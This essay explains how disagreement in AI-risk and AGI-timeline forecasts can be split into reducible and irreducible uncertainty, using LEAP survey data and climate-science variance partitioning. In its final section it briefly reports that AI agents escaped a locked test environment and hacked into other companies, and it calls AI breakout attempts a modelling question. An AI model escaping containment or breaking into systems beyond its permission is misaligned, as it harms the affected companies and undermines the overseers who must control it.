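# Splitting disagreement about AI risk into reducible ignorance and irreducible uncertainty

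## What experts disagree about, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern either when it will reach a stated level of ability (an AI timeline) or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In some surveys, catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, while in other studies it means existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Experts differ widely on both questions, and governments, companies and research funders have to act despite the disagreement.

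Experts' forecasts of AI risk differ partly because of missing evidence that someone could collect, and partly because of events that are still undecided, such as a vote in a parliament that has yet to be elected. A funder who hopes to narrow the disagreement needs to know how large each part is, because research can reduce only the first. Climate scientists already divide the spread of their projections roughly this way, but it is less clear whether the same division works for forecasts about AI.

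### Current forecasts of timelines and catastrophe

Much of the current data comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute also asks members of the public many of the same questions.

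In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the demanding definition they used. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.

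Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and a year of 2047.

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another. The year 2050 is a conditional forecast, which assumes that some event happens. Multiplying the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption by the 80% chance of the event gives about a 40% chance overall, and the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two parts may come from different people.

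AGI existing is also different from a panel agreeing that it exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a related problem with an earlier LEAP question about what share of panelists would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The LEAP team's report at first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity, and the team later corrected the wording. Answers to the AGI question are probabilities, but they are probabilities that a panel will conclude AGI exists, and a panel can be slow to do so.

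The questions in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, were about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that, within a five-year period, kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Experts gave the probability that AI causes a catastrophe under two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median forecasts without specifying a scenario, along with forecasts from four leading AI models that answered a similar question in September.

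| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute says risk is roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is above twelve. The AI models' estimates for 2050 also differ by a factor of five, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

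Some estimates fall far outside this range. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose estimate it reports as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That is five times the median expert's figure for the death of a tenth of humanity over the whole century, even though extinction is a narrower event and so cannot be more likely over the same period.

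The forecasters are much closer on smaller harms. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters' written reasons disagreed about whether harm would ever grow to the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

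### Disagreement without uncertainty, and uncertainty without disagreement

Members of a group disagree when they give different answers, and each of them may also be uncertain, meaning unsure of the answer. Surveys tend to show both at once, which makes the two easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other.

Suppose one engineer is certain AGI will arrive in 2032 and a colleague is certain it will arrive in 2070. They disagree by 38 years, though neither is uncertain about the date. At least one of them is wrong, and they might find out which by spending an afternoon comparing their reasons.

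Suppose that a hundred people each give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They agree completely, but each is very unsure when AGI will arrive. If they all reason from the same evidence, they have nothing to teach one another, and only new evidence could reduce their uncertainty.

A published median cannot show which of these situations produced it. For example, in LEAP the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those medians could come from forecasters who each answered about 50%, the most unsure anyone can be on a yes-or-no question, or from groups in which half thought a restriction nearly certain and half thought it nearly impossible.

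Where LEAP has reported the spread between individual forecasts, it is large. In the survey's first waves, in 2025, panelists forecast AI-discovered drugs' share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. The central forecast was 50% for the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts and 10% for the quarter with the lowest.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

A person tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. A bystander should give heads a probability of one half. The result is already settled, so the bystander is unsure only because the hand hides it. Risk specialists call this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Before the toss, the bystander would also have given heads one half, but there was no result to see yet. Uncertainty about an outcome that chance has not yet settled is called aleatory, from the Latin word for dice.

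A bystander would assign the same probability to heads whether a coin has been tossed and covered by a hand or has not yet been tossed. Lifting the hand would end the uncertainty about the covered coin, but looking at the untossed coin would not reveal how it will land.

The untossed coin is a less clear case of irreducible uncertainty than it seems, because a laboratory that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb could work out a good deal about how it would land. Engineers who assess the safety of structures often face this difficulty, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, address it by defining the terms from the modeler's point of view. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this definition, a better instrument can turn an aleatory uncertainty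 into an epistemic one. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides on their paper, attributes the distinction more to the analyst's choice of model than to nature.

Reducible ignorance and irreducible uncertainty can also be present in the same problem. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. Gusts are a matter of chance, but engineers have only a limited record of past measurements from which to estimate how often strong ones occur. Their estimate of the odds therefore rests on incomplete knowledge, and it improves as the record grows.

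If the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a matter of convention, it may not be worth drawing, and practice varies. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method for earthquake hazards that requires analysts to handle the two kinds separately and to show users the full epistemic (reducible) part. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States notes an opposing view, that the classification is unimportant where it is ambiguous and makes no difference to the decision.

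The distinction between chance and ignorance can matter a great deal for a risk that repeats. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that ignoring this dependence leads to wrong probabilities. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of striking in its first year. If that 2% is pure chance, drawn afresh every year, the probability of at least one strike in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But suppose the 2% comes partly from ignorance of how the danger works, with an 80% chance that it is harmless and a 20% chance that it strikes with a probability of 10% every year. The 50-year probability is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 20%, because the risk stays at zero in the harmless case. Two forecasters who give the same risk for next year may therefore differ by a factor of three over 50 years if one treats the uncertainty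 as chance and the other treats it as ignorance.

### Human choice

The person with the coin may also decide not to toss it, or may lay it on the table heads up. The outcome then depends on a choice that person may not have made yet, rather than on chance or on a measurement the bystander lacks.

Forecasts about AI often depend on choices of this kind. The median expert in wave 9 gave a 25% chance of a restricted release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restricted release under the Forecasting Research Institute's rules because both models were already out. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than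 half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, though this does not show whether anyone will act on that preference.

There are two reasons to keep choice apart from chance. The first is that decision-makers have no use for a probability of their own decision. A minister who must rule on a release gains nothing from hearing that experts put the odds of approval at 50%. A forecast of the consequences of each ruling would help, which is why LEAP asks about slow and rapid progress separately. (Those two scenarios are not pure choices, since the speed of progress depends both on how hard the technical problems turn out to be and on what people do.) The second reason is that forecasts can change choices, whereas publishing the odds of a coin toss doesn't affect how the coin lands. A government that reads an alarming forecast, for example, may take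 steps that make it false.

### Reducible by what evidence, for whom, and by what date

Calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without specifying what evidence would reduce it, who could get that evidence, and when. With the covered coin, the evidence is a look under the hand. The person who tossed it may have already looked and have no uncertainty left, while the bystander has to ask. If the bystander is betting on the result, looking helps only before the betting closes.

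The date of the decision matters most for forecasts, because we will eventually learn the answer to nearly every question about the future. By 2100 everybody will know whether the LEAP panel came to agree that AGI exists, but that won't help a legislature that has to vote on a safety law in 2028. Uncertainty therefore counts as reducible ignorance if obtainable evidence could remove it before the decision it bears on, and as irreducible uncertainty otherwise.

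The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty differs from the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. If a coin has been tossed, covered and locked in a safe until the day after betting closes, a bystander's uncertainty about how it landed is entirely epistemic, but it can't be reduced in time to bet. Aleatory uncertainty can also be reducible. If the toss is scheduled for noon and betting stays open until one o'clock, the uncertainty at breakfast is pure chance, but a bettor can reduce it by waiting for the toss.

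In AI, too, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on who can get the evidence. A company that has trained a new model can test it for dangerous abilities months before release. An outside forecaster may have to wait until the company publishes its results or the public gets access. A forecaster who is still waiting and has to advise a government next week can't reduce the uncertainty in time, even though the company could reduce it this week.

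### Measuring spread

Dividing a spread into parts requires a way to measure it, usually variance, which is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2035, 2045 or 2070. The mean is 2050, the distances from it are 15, 5 and 20 years, and their squares are 225, 25 and 400, so the variance is 650 ÷ 3, or about 217. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 15 years. Squaring gives distant values great weight, so moving the last date from 2070 to 2100 nearly quadruples the variance, to about 817. Variance is useful despite this because the variances of unrelated causes add up. If two unrelated causes of delay have standard deviations of 3 and 4 years, their variances are 9 and 16, which sum to 25, so the first cause accounts for 36% of the total. Standard deviations don't add this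 way, and the two causes together have a standard deviation of 5 years rather than 7.

The same arithmetic applies to one person's doubts and to the differences between people. Within-forecaster variance is the uncertainty each forecaster expresses about the outcome, and it is the only kind present among the hundred people who share one forecast. Between-forecaster variance comes from differences among forecasters' central expectations, as with the two engineers and their fixed dates. Real panels have both kinds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts across all the questions in LEAP's first waves. If every expert on the panel adopted the same central expectation, about half of the variation would remain.

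## How climate scientists divide the spread of their projections

Splitting the LEAP panel's variation into uncertainty within forecasters and differences between them shows whose uncertainty it is, but not what causes it. Climate scientists instead divide the spread of their projections by cause.

A climate projection is a calculation of future temperature, rainfall or some other quantity, made with a computer model of the atmosphere, oceans and land. Two projections for the same year can differ for three reasons. The scientists may have assumed different future emissions of greenhouse gases, and the spread this produces is scenario uncertainty. They may have used different models, which respond differently to the same emissions, and that spread is model uncertainty. Weather and ocean currents also fluctuate without any outside push, so one model run twice on the same emissions, from slightly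 different starting points, gives two different results. Climate scientists call this internal variability. (The nearest counterparts for AI are policy choices, rival theories of progress and chance events.)

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, measured the three parts to see how much of the spread better climate science could remove. It could not reduce scenario uncertainty, because emissions depend on what societies do. They thought new observations, theory and better models could potentially reduce model uncertainty, however far ahead the projection looked. They thought the uncertainty from internal variability could be reduced only for the next decade or so, by starting each model from the measured state of the oceans.

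### The calculation step by step

The data came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run their models on shared scenarios. Hawkins and Sutton took 15 global models from its third round, CMIP3, and used one run of each model for each of the high, medium and low emissions paths, which gave them 45 projections of surface air temperature up to 2100.

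They first separated each run's long-term trend from its short-term fluctuations. To do this they fitted a smooth curve to the run's temperatures from 1950 to 2099, using a fourth-order polynomial, which is a curve that can change direction at most three times. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions, and whatever the curve missed (the residuals) as internal variability. In symbols:

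X(m, s, t) = i(m, s) + x(m, s, t) + ε(m, s, t)

Here X is the temperature that model m gives for year t under scenario s, i is a reference temperature, usually the run's average for 1971–2000, x is the warming since then along the smooth curve, and ε is the residual.

They then weighted each model by how well it reproduced past warming. The weight is 1 ÷ (observed warming + the size of the model's error), where observed warming is about 0.25°C, the difference between the world's temperature in 2000 and its 1971–2000 average. A model with no error gets a weight of 4, and a model that is wrong by 0.1°C gets about 2.9. The penalty is mild, and they found that weighting made little difference to the results.

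What remains is to calculate three variances and add them up:

- V = the variance of the residuals ε, averaged over models
- M(t) = the variance of x(m, s, t) across models, averaged over scenarios
- S(t) = the variance across scenarios of the models' mean warming
- T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

V is internal variability, M is model uncertainty, S is scenario uncertainty and T is the total. V doesn't depend on t because Hawkins and Sutton assumed that natural fluctuations stay the same size throughout the century. Dividing V, M or S by T gives its share of the total. For forecasts of a decade's average temperature, they first averaged the residuals over ten years, which shrinks V because warm and cold years partly cancel.

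### A worked example with two models

Suppose two equally weighted models project the following warming along their smooth curves, in degrees Celsius, and the residuals have a variance of 0.01.

| | Low emissions | High emissions | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean of the models | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Under low emissions the models lie 0.3 degrees either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.3², or 0.09. Under high emissions they lie 0.5 degrees either side, so their variance is 0.25. Model uncertainty is the average of the two variances, 0.17. The scenario means, 1.3 and 2.5 degrees, lie 0.6 degrees either side of their average, 1.9, so scenario uncertainty is 0.6², or 0.36. Adding 0.01 for internal variability gives a total variance of 0.54.

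Scenario uncertainty therefore makes up 67% of the total variance, model uncertainty 31% and internal variability 2%. On these numbers, even perfect climate science could remove only a third of the variance, and the rest would remain until people settled on an emissions path.

### When models and scenarios interact

Hawkins and Sutton assumed that the three sources of uncertainty do not interact. In the example, though, moving from low to high emissions adds 1.0 degree in model A and 1.4 degrees in model B, which widens the gap between the models from 0.6 degrees to 1.0. The models' disagreement therefore depends on the scenario, which statisticians call an interaction.

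Yip, Ferro, Hawkins and colleagues (2011) measured the interaction between model and scenario separately in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*. They used analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, to split each result into an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the scenario, the interaction and noise.

Model A's mean across scenarios is 1.5 degrees and model B's is 2.3, each 0.4 from the overall mean of 1.9. The variance due to the models alone is therefore 0.4², or 0.16. Without interaction, model A's projection under low emissions would be the overall mean minus 0.4 for the model and 0.6 for the scenario, or 0.9. Its projection is 1.0, which is 0.1 higher. The other three projections are also 0.1 above or below their values without interaction, so the variance of the interaction is 0.1², or 0.01.

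The 0.17 that Hawkins and Sutton's formula gives for model uncertainty is the sum of 0.16 for the models and 0.01 for the interaction. Yip and colleagues proved that in general the formula's model term is the sum of these two parts. The formula's total is still correct when every model has equal weight and has run every scenario. Calculating the variances in the opposite order, first across scenarios within each model, would give 0.37 for scenarios and 0.16 for models, because the scenario term would then include the interaction.

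The estimate of how much variance research could remove depends on whether the interaction is counted as model or scenario uncertainty. Suppose scientists proved that model A was right while emissions were still undecided. The remaining variance would be 0.26, with 0.25 from A's two scenarios and 0.01 from noise. If they proved model B right instead, it would be 0.50, with 0.49 from B's two scenarios and 0.01 from noise. The average of the two is 0.38, so identifying the right model would reduce the total of 0.54 by 0.16 on average. The average reduction would be the full 0.17 only if the path of emissions were already known. The reduction also depends heavily on which model is right, since proving B right would remove only 0.04.

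Yip and colleagues needed at least two runs of each model under each scenario to tell an interaction from noise without fitting curves. Only seven CMIP3 models had them, which gave 42 runs. In those data the interaction grew from almost nothing to about 5% of the total within two decades and then stayed near that level. By late in the century it was larger than internal variability. Paul Northrop pointed out that there were 97,200 ways to choose these pairs of runs from the archive, and that the results depended on the choice. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2013) accepted this in *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"*, repeated their analysis on six of the possible selections and found that their main conclusions held.

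### How the shares change with time and place

Internal variability stays about the same size while model and scenario uncertainty grow, so its share of the total shrinks in longer-range projections. For regional temperatures in the next decade, Hawkins and Sutton found that it made up 40% to 60% of the total in most places. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere, and at high latitudes it exceeded 70%. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, but model uncertainty remained the largest at high latitudes, where models differ over how much melting ice and other feedbacks amplify warming.

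Scenario uncertainty starts small because temperature responds slowly to emissions. The high, medium and low paths gave nearly the same global temperature until about 2025, and scenario uncertainty contributed very little to the spread for about the first 30 years. Future emissions policy therefore matters much more to a planner looking 90 years ahead than to one looking 20 years ahead, who can almost ignore it.

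Internal variability also makes up a larger share of the spread for a small region such as the British Isles than for the world, because natural fluctuations in different places partly cancel in a global average.

A funder can use shares like these to estimate how much a given improvement would reduce the total uncertainty. If internal variability is half of the total, cutting it by 20% reduces the total by 10%. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that such a cut would reduce the total by 8% to 12% for the next decade in most regions. An earlier study gave them some evidence that a cut was possible. It had halved the variance of one model's forecast errors for the first decade by starting the model from ocean observations. For the fourth decade, a 20% cut in model uncertainty would reduce the total by well over 10% in many regions.

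They also measured the spread relative to the warming itself. This fractional uncertainty is 1.65 × √T divided by the mean warming. The factor is 1.65 because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.65 standard deviations of the mean. In the two-model example, fractional uncertainty is 1.65 × √0.54 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.64. For global temperature, measured from 2000, it was lowest about 40 years ahead, so forecasts at that range can be more informative, relative to the change they predict, than forecasts for next year. At shorter ranges the warming is still small compared with the spread, and at longer ranges the scenarios move apart.

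Uncertainty divides differently for rainfall than for temperature. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third. After that, model uncertainty was usually the largest, and scenario uncertainty was small or negligible almost throughout. They also calculated that completely removing model uncertainty would only modestly improve regional rainfall forecasts for the next few decades, because natural fluctuations would still hide most of the change.

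### Rerunning one model many times

The curve-fitting step is a weak point in the method. If a natural fluctuation lasts for several decades, the fitted curve follows it, and the calculation counts the fluctuation as part of the model's response to emissions. Because each model has different fluctuations, two models can then seem to respond differently to emissions when they differ only by chance. This puts irreducible uncertainty in the part that Hawkins and Sutton considered reducible.

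Scientists can avoid the curve by running one model many times on the same emissions, changing only the starting state. The average of the runs shows the model's response to emissions, and the differences between them show its internal variability. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) used seven such sets of runs, called large ensembles, each with 16 to 100 runs of a different model.

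They used the ensembles to test the older curve-fitting method, applying it to runs of a single model as if each run had come from a different model. The true model uncertainty was therefore zero, and any the method found was an error. For global temperature, the error peaked around 2020 at about 10% of the total uncertainty on average, and at between 8% and 20% depending on the model. It fell below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, Hawkins and Sutton's regional example, it peaked at between 10% and 50%.

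Using many models makes up for part of this error. For global temperature, the curve-fitting method applied to 28 models gave nearly the same shares as the large ensembles. Lehner and colleagues reported a larger difference for rainfall in small areas, where model uncertainty in the fourth decade made up an average of 59% of the total with the curve-fitting method and 34% with the large ensembles. A funder relying on the first figure would greatly overestimate how much local rainfall forecasts could gain from better models.

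Large ensembles also take a great deal of computing time, and Mankin, Lehner and colleagues (2020) add in *The value of initial condition large ensembles to robust adaptation decision‐making* that they may be redundant and biased. Few of the seven ensembles had runs for more than one scenario, so Lehner and colleagues had to take scenario uncertainty from CMIP5, the project's fifth round. Models also differ in the size of the natural fluctuations they simulate. For global temperature at the start of the century, the share of the spread due to internal variability can change by almost 50 percentage points depending on which model is used to estimate it. Scientists can't predict the fluctuations themselves decades ahead, but better observations could show which models get their size right.

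### Scenarios without probabilities and models chosen by availability

Large ensembles do not solve how to weigh the emissions scenarios, which are what-if cases whose designers attached no probabilities to them. Hawkins and Sutton's formula nonetheless counts each scenario equally, and critics said their early charts seemed to present the average of all the scenarios as a best estimate. Lehner and colleagues changed their own charts to avoid that impression.

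Giving every scenario equal weight can determine which source of uncertainty looks largest. In the two-model example, suppose high emissions have a 90% chance and low emissions 10%. The variance between scenarios falls from 0.36 to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.2², or about 0.13. Model uncertainty rises to 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, because the models disagree more under high emissions. Changing only the scenario weights therefore lowers scenario uncertainty from 67% of the total to 35% and raises model uncertainty from 31% to 63%.

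The choice of models is just as arbitrary. Hawkins and Sutton included every model for which all three scenario runs were available. They acknowledged that this made their data an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the models were those that modelling centres happened to have produced, not a random sample of all plausible models. Some models share parts or ideas, so 15 models may provide fewer than 15 independent estimates. Models can also leave out the same processes. Most of the CMIP3 results, for example, left out the effect of warming on how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, and Hawkins and Sutton thought it likely that each of their three estimates was too low.

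### The difference between spread and error

The calculation measures how much projections differ from one another. A planner needs to know how much they are likely to differ from what actually happens. Hawkins and Sutton called the first quantity spread and the second skill. They warned that the two can differ, and noted that weather forecasters had rarely found a simple relationship between them.

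In the worked example, suppose the world follows the high-emissions path and warms by 3.5 degrees. Model A projected 2.0 and model B projected 3.0, so their errors are 1.5 and 0.5 degrees. The average squared error is (2.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 1.25. Of this, 0.25 is the variance between the models, which scientists could have calculated in advance. The other 1.00 is the squared distance between the models' mean of 2.5 and the actual 3.5. It comes from an error that both models share, so scientists could not have found it by comparing the models with each other.

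A small model share can therefore mean that scientists understand the climate well, or that all their models make the same mistake. The spread can also be larger than the real uncertainty if the ensemble includes models that conflict with observations. Scientists need evidence from outside the ensemble to check for either problem. They can't yet compare projections to 2100 with the outcome, so they have to test the models against past climates and recent warming, and on short forecasts.

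### Whether research narrowed the range

Hawkins and Sutton called model uncertainty *potentially* reducible. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, provides the best long record of whether research has reduced that uncertainty. It has a standard definition, and scientists have published ranges for it since 1979.

The first widely used range came from nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, and the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) explains how they arrived at it. They had five model predictions, only one of them published, from two American laboratories. They judged that one laboratory's models probably underestimated certain feedbacks and the other's overestimated them, so they took 2°C from the first as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the second as an upper bound. They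 then added a margin for error of 0.5°C at the bottom and, because they were unsure about high clouds, 1°C at the top. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which the report stated as near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. Half of the range's width was the scientists' own allowance for what the models might have missed.

The range hardly moved for four decades. The one interruption came when the fourth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, raised the lower end to 2°C. The fifth put it back to 1.5°C. Marotzke, a climate scientist who helped lead a chapter of the newest assessment, describes both changes in a personal account, *The newest IPCC report*.

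Hawkins and Sutton discuss a 2007 paper by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, who argued that the slow progress had fundamental causes. Warming causes changes, such as melting ice, that lead to more warming. If doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming without these feedbacks, and the feedbacks supply a fraction f of the final warming, the final warming is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f). With f at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it is 2.4, 3.0 and 4.0°C. Equal increases in f produce larger and larger increases in warming, so high values are hard to rule out even when the feedbacks are measured well. Hawkins and Sutton replied that warming over the next few decades depends less on this long-run figure, and that if there were limits to progress, nobody had shown that science had reached them.

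The range eventually narrowed. The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The fifth assessment's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, so the width fell by half. If the two distributions have the same shape, the variance fell by three quarters. The narrower estimate also reduced the assessed range of future warming under each emissions scenario. The sixth assessment was still the IPCC's latest when Somerville (2025) described it in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*.

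Marotzke gives most of the credit to a 2020 study led by Steven Sherwood and Mark Webb. It combined evidence on how feedbacks work, temperature measurements since the nineteenth century and traces of ancient climates. The study did not use the sensitivities of the big climate models as evidence, so scientists could judge the models against its result. It grew out of an international programme on clouds and climate sensitivity that began in 2012, and this coordinated effort did in about eight years what the previous three decades of work had not. Clouds had been a known weakness since 1979. The IPCC reports that the uncertainty about their feedback fell by about half between its fifth and sixth assessments, though they remain the largest source of uncertainty about feedbacks.

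The record supports Hawkins and Sutton's view that research could reduce this uncertainty, but it also shows that reducible uncertainty can persist for many years. A government setting emissions policy in 1995 had essentially the same range for climate sensitivity as one in 1979. For the 1995 decision, the uncertainty was irreducible in practice, even though later evidence removed much of it.

While the assessed range narrowed, the models' sensitivities moved further apart. In CMIP6, the project's sixth round, a third of the models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, according to *Increased risk of near term global warming due to a recent AMOC weakening*. Three CMIP6 models used in *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* have sensitivities of 2.6, 4.1 and 5.6°C. Applying Hawkins and Sutton's method to the newer models therefore gives a larger "reducible"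 part than before. Lehner and colleagues calculated the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe. Internal variability accounts for the rest.

| Decade | Model share, CMIP5 | Model share, CMIP6 | Scenario share, CMIP5 | Scenario share, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 14% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 26% | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 24% | 45% | 74% | 54% |

Part of the change arises because the CMIP5 scenarios separate after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the newer ones had less time to diverge by each date. But both sets span the same range of greenhouse warming by 2100, and Lehner and colleagues found that model uncertainty had also grown in absolute terms.

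The IPCC found some of the models with the highest climate sensitivities less consistent with recent warming and ancient climates than models nearer the middle, and its range for future warming is narrower than the spread of the CMIP6 models. When Lehner and colleagues gave more weight to models that matched the warming observed between 1981 and 2014, model uncertainty about global temperature fell at first, more so in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and the two rounds came closer together. A funder who took the unweighted CMIP6 spread as a measure of ignorance would have concluded that scientists knew less about future warming than before, even though evidence had halved the likely range of climate sensitivity.

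## Matching the climate categories to AI

To divide AI forecasts the way climate scientists divide their projections, an analyst has to decide what counts as a scenario, a model and a natural fluctuation. Climate scientists feed emissions into a computer model from outside and can rerun it, so their setup largely determines these categories. AI forecasters mostly work without such a model, so the analyst has to define the categories before collecting any forecasts.

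### A counterpart for each component

Scenario uncertainty should cover what governments, companies and investors choose to do: whether they regulate or pause the training of new models, how much they spend on computing power, and how widely they deploy the models. These choices need their own category because people can change them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people's actions determine the size of the risk, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, any single figure for the chance of disaster averages over choices that could lead to very different risks.

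Model uncertainty should cover rival accounts of what follows from the same choices. Two researchers may agree that a company will spend $10 billion on training a model and that no law will stop it, yet disagree about whether the model will cope with problems unlike any in its training data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat this as one of the main disputes behind AI timelines. (Language models drafted most of their report, published by the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed and checked the work.) Rival accounts can differ in their numbers as well as their structure. Lehner and colleagues note that a single climate model can respond differently when scientists vary its uncertain parameters. Likewise, if two forecasters use the same model of AI progress but enter different estimates of the human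 brain's computing power, their disagreement counts as model uncertainty.

Internal variability should cover whatever would differ if history ran twice with the same choices and the same mechanisms. A researcher might find a key algorithm in 2028 or in 2031, a war might start or not, and a close election might go either way. Elections belong here even though voters choose, because no company or regulator using the forecast can decide the result and small accidents can change it. The AI law that the winner then passes is a choice and belongs with the scenarios.

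An analyst can sort most items in two steps. If fixing the listed choices would settle the matter, it is scenario uncertainty. If not, but a correct account of how AI progress works would settle it, it is model uncertainty. Anything left over is internal variability.

### Six contested items

| Item | Main category | Why it is hard to place |
|---|---|---|
| A chip shortage | Internal variability | A government can cause one with an export ban |
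| A lab's decision to delay a model | Scenario uncertainty | The lab may be reacting to an accident |
| The returns to automated research | Model uncertainty | Spending affects how much research AI does |
| A serious accident | Internal variability | Precautions change how often accidents happen |
| A change of government | Internal variability | The new government's laws are choices |
| How fast businesses adopt AI | Model uncertainty | Regulators can slow adoption |

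The chip shortage is easier to classify when its cause and effect are considered separately. An earthquake that closes a factory is chance, while a government export ban is a choice. In either case, whether losing a third of the world's new chips would delay AGI by six months or three years is a modeling question. Accidents can be divided similarly. How closely a lab watches its systems is a choice, how often those systems try to break out is a modeling question, and whether an attempt succeeds on a particular day is largely chance.

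Two events of 2026 show why a lab's delay is hard to categorize. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay, so it fits the scenario category well. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. If OpenAI would pause after any such accident, that rule belongs in the model, but if its managers might equally have carried on, the pause was a choice and fits the scenario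 category. Outsiders rarely know which is true, so an analyst has to assume one or the other and state the assumption.

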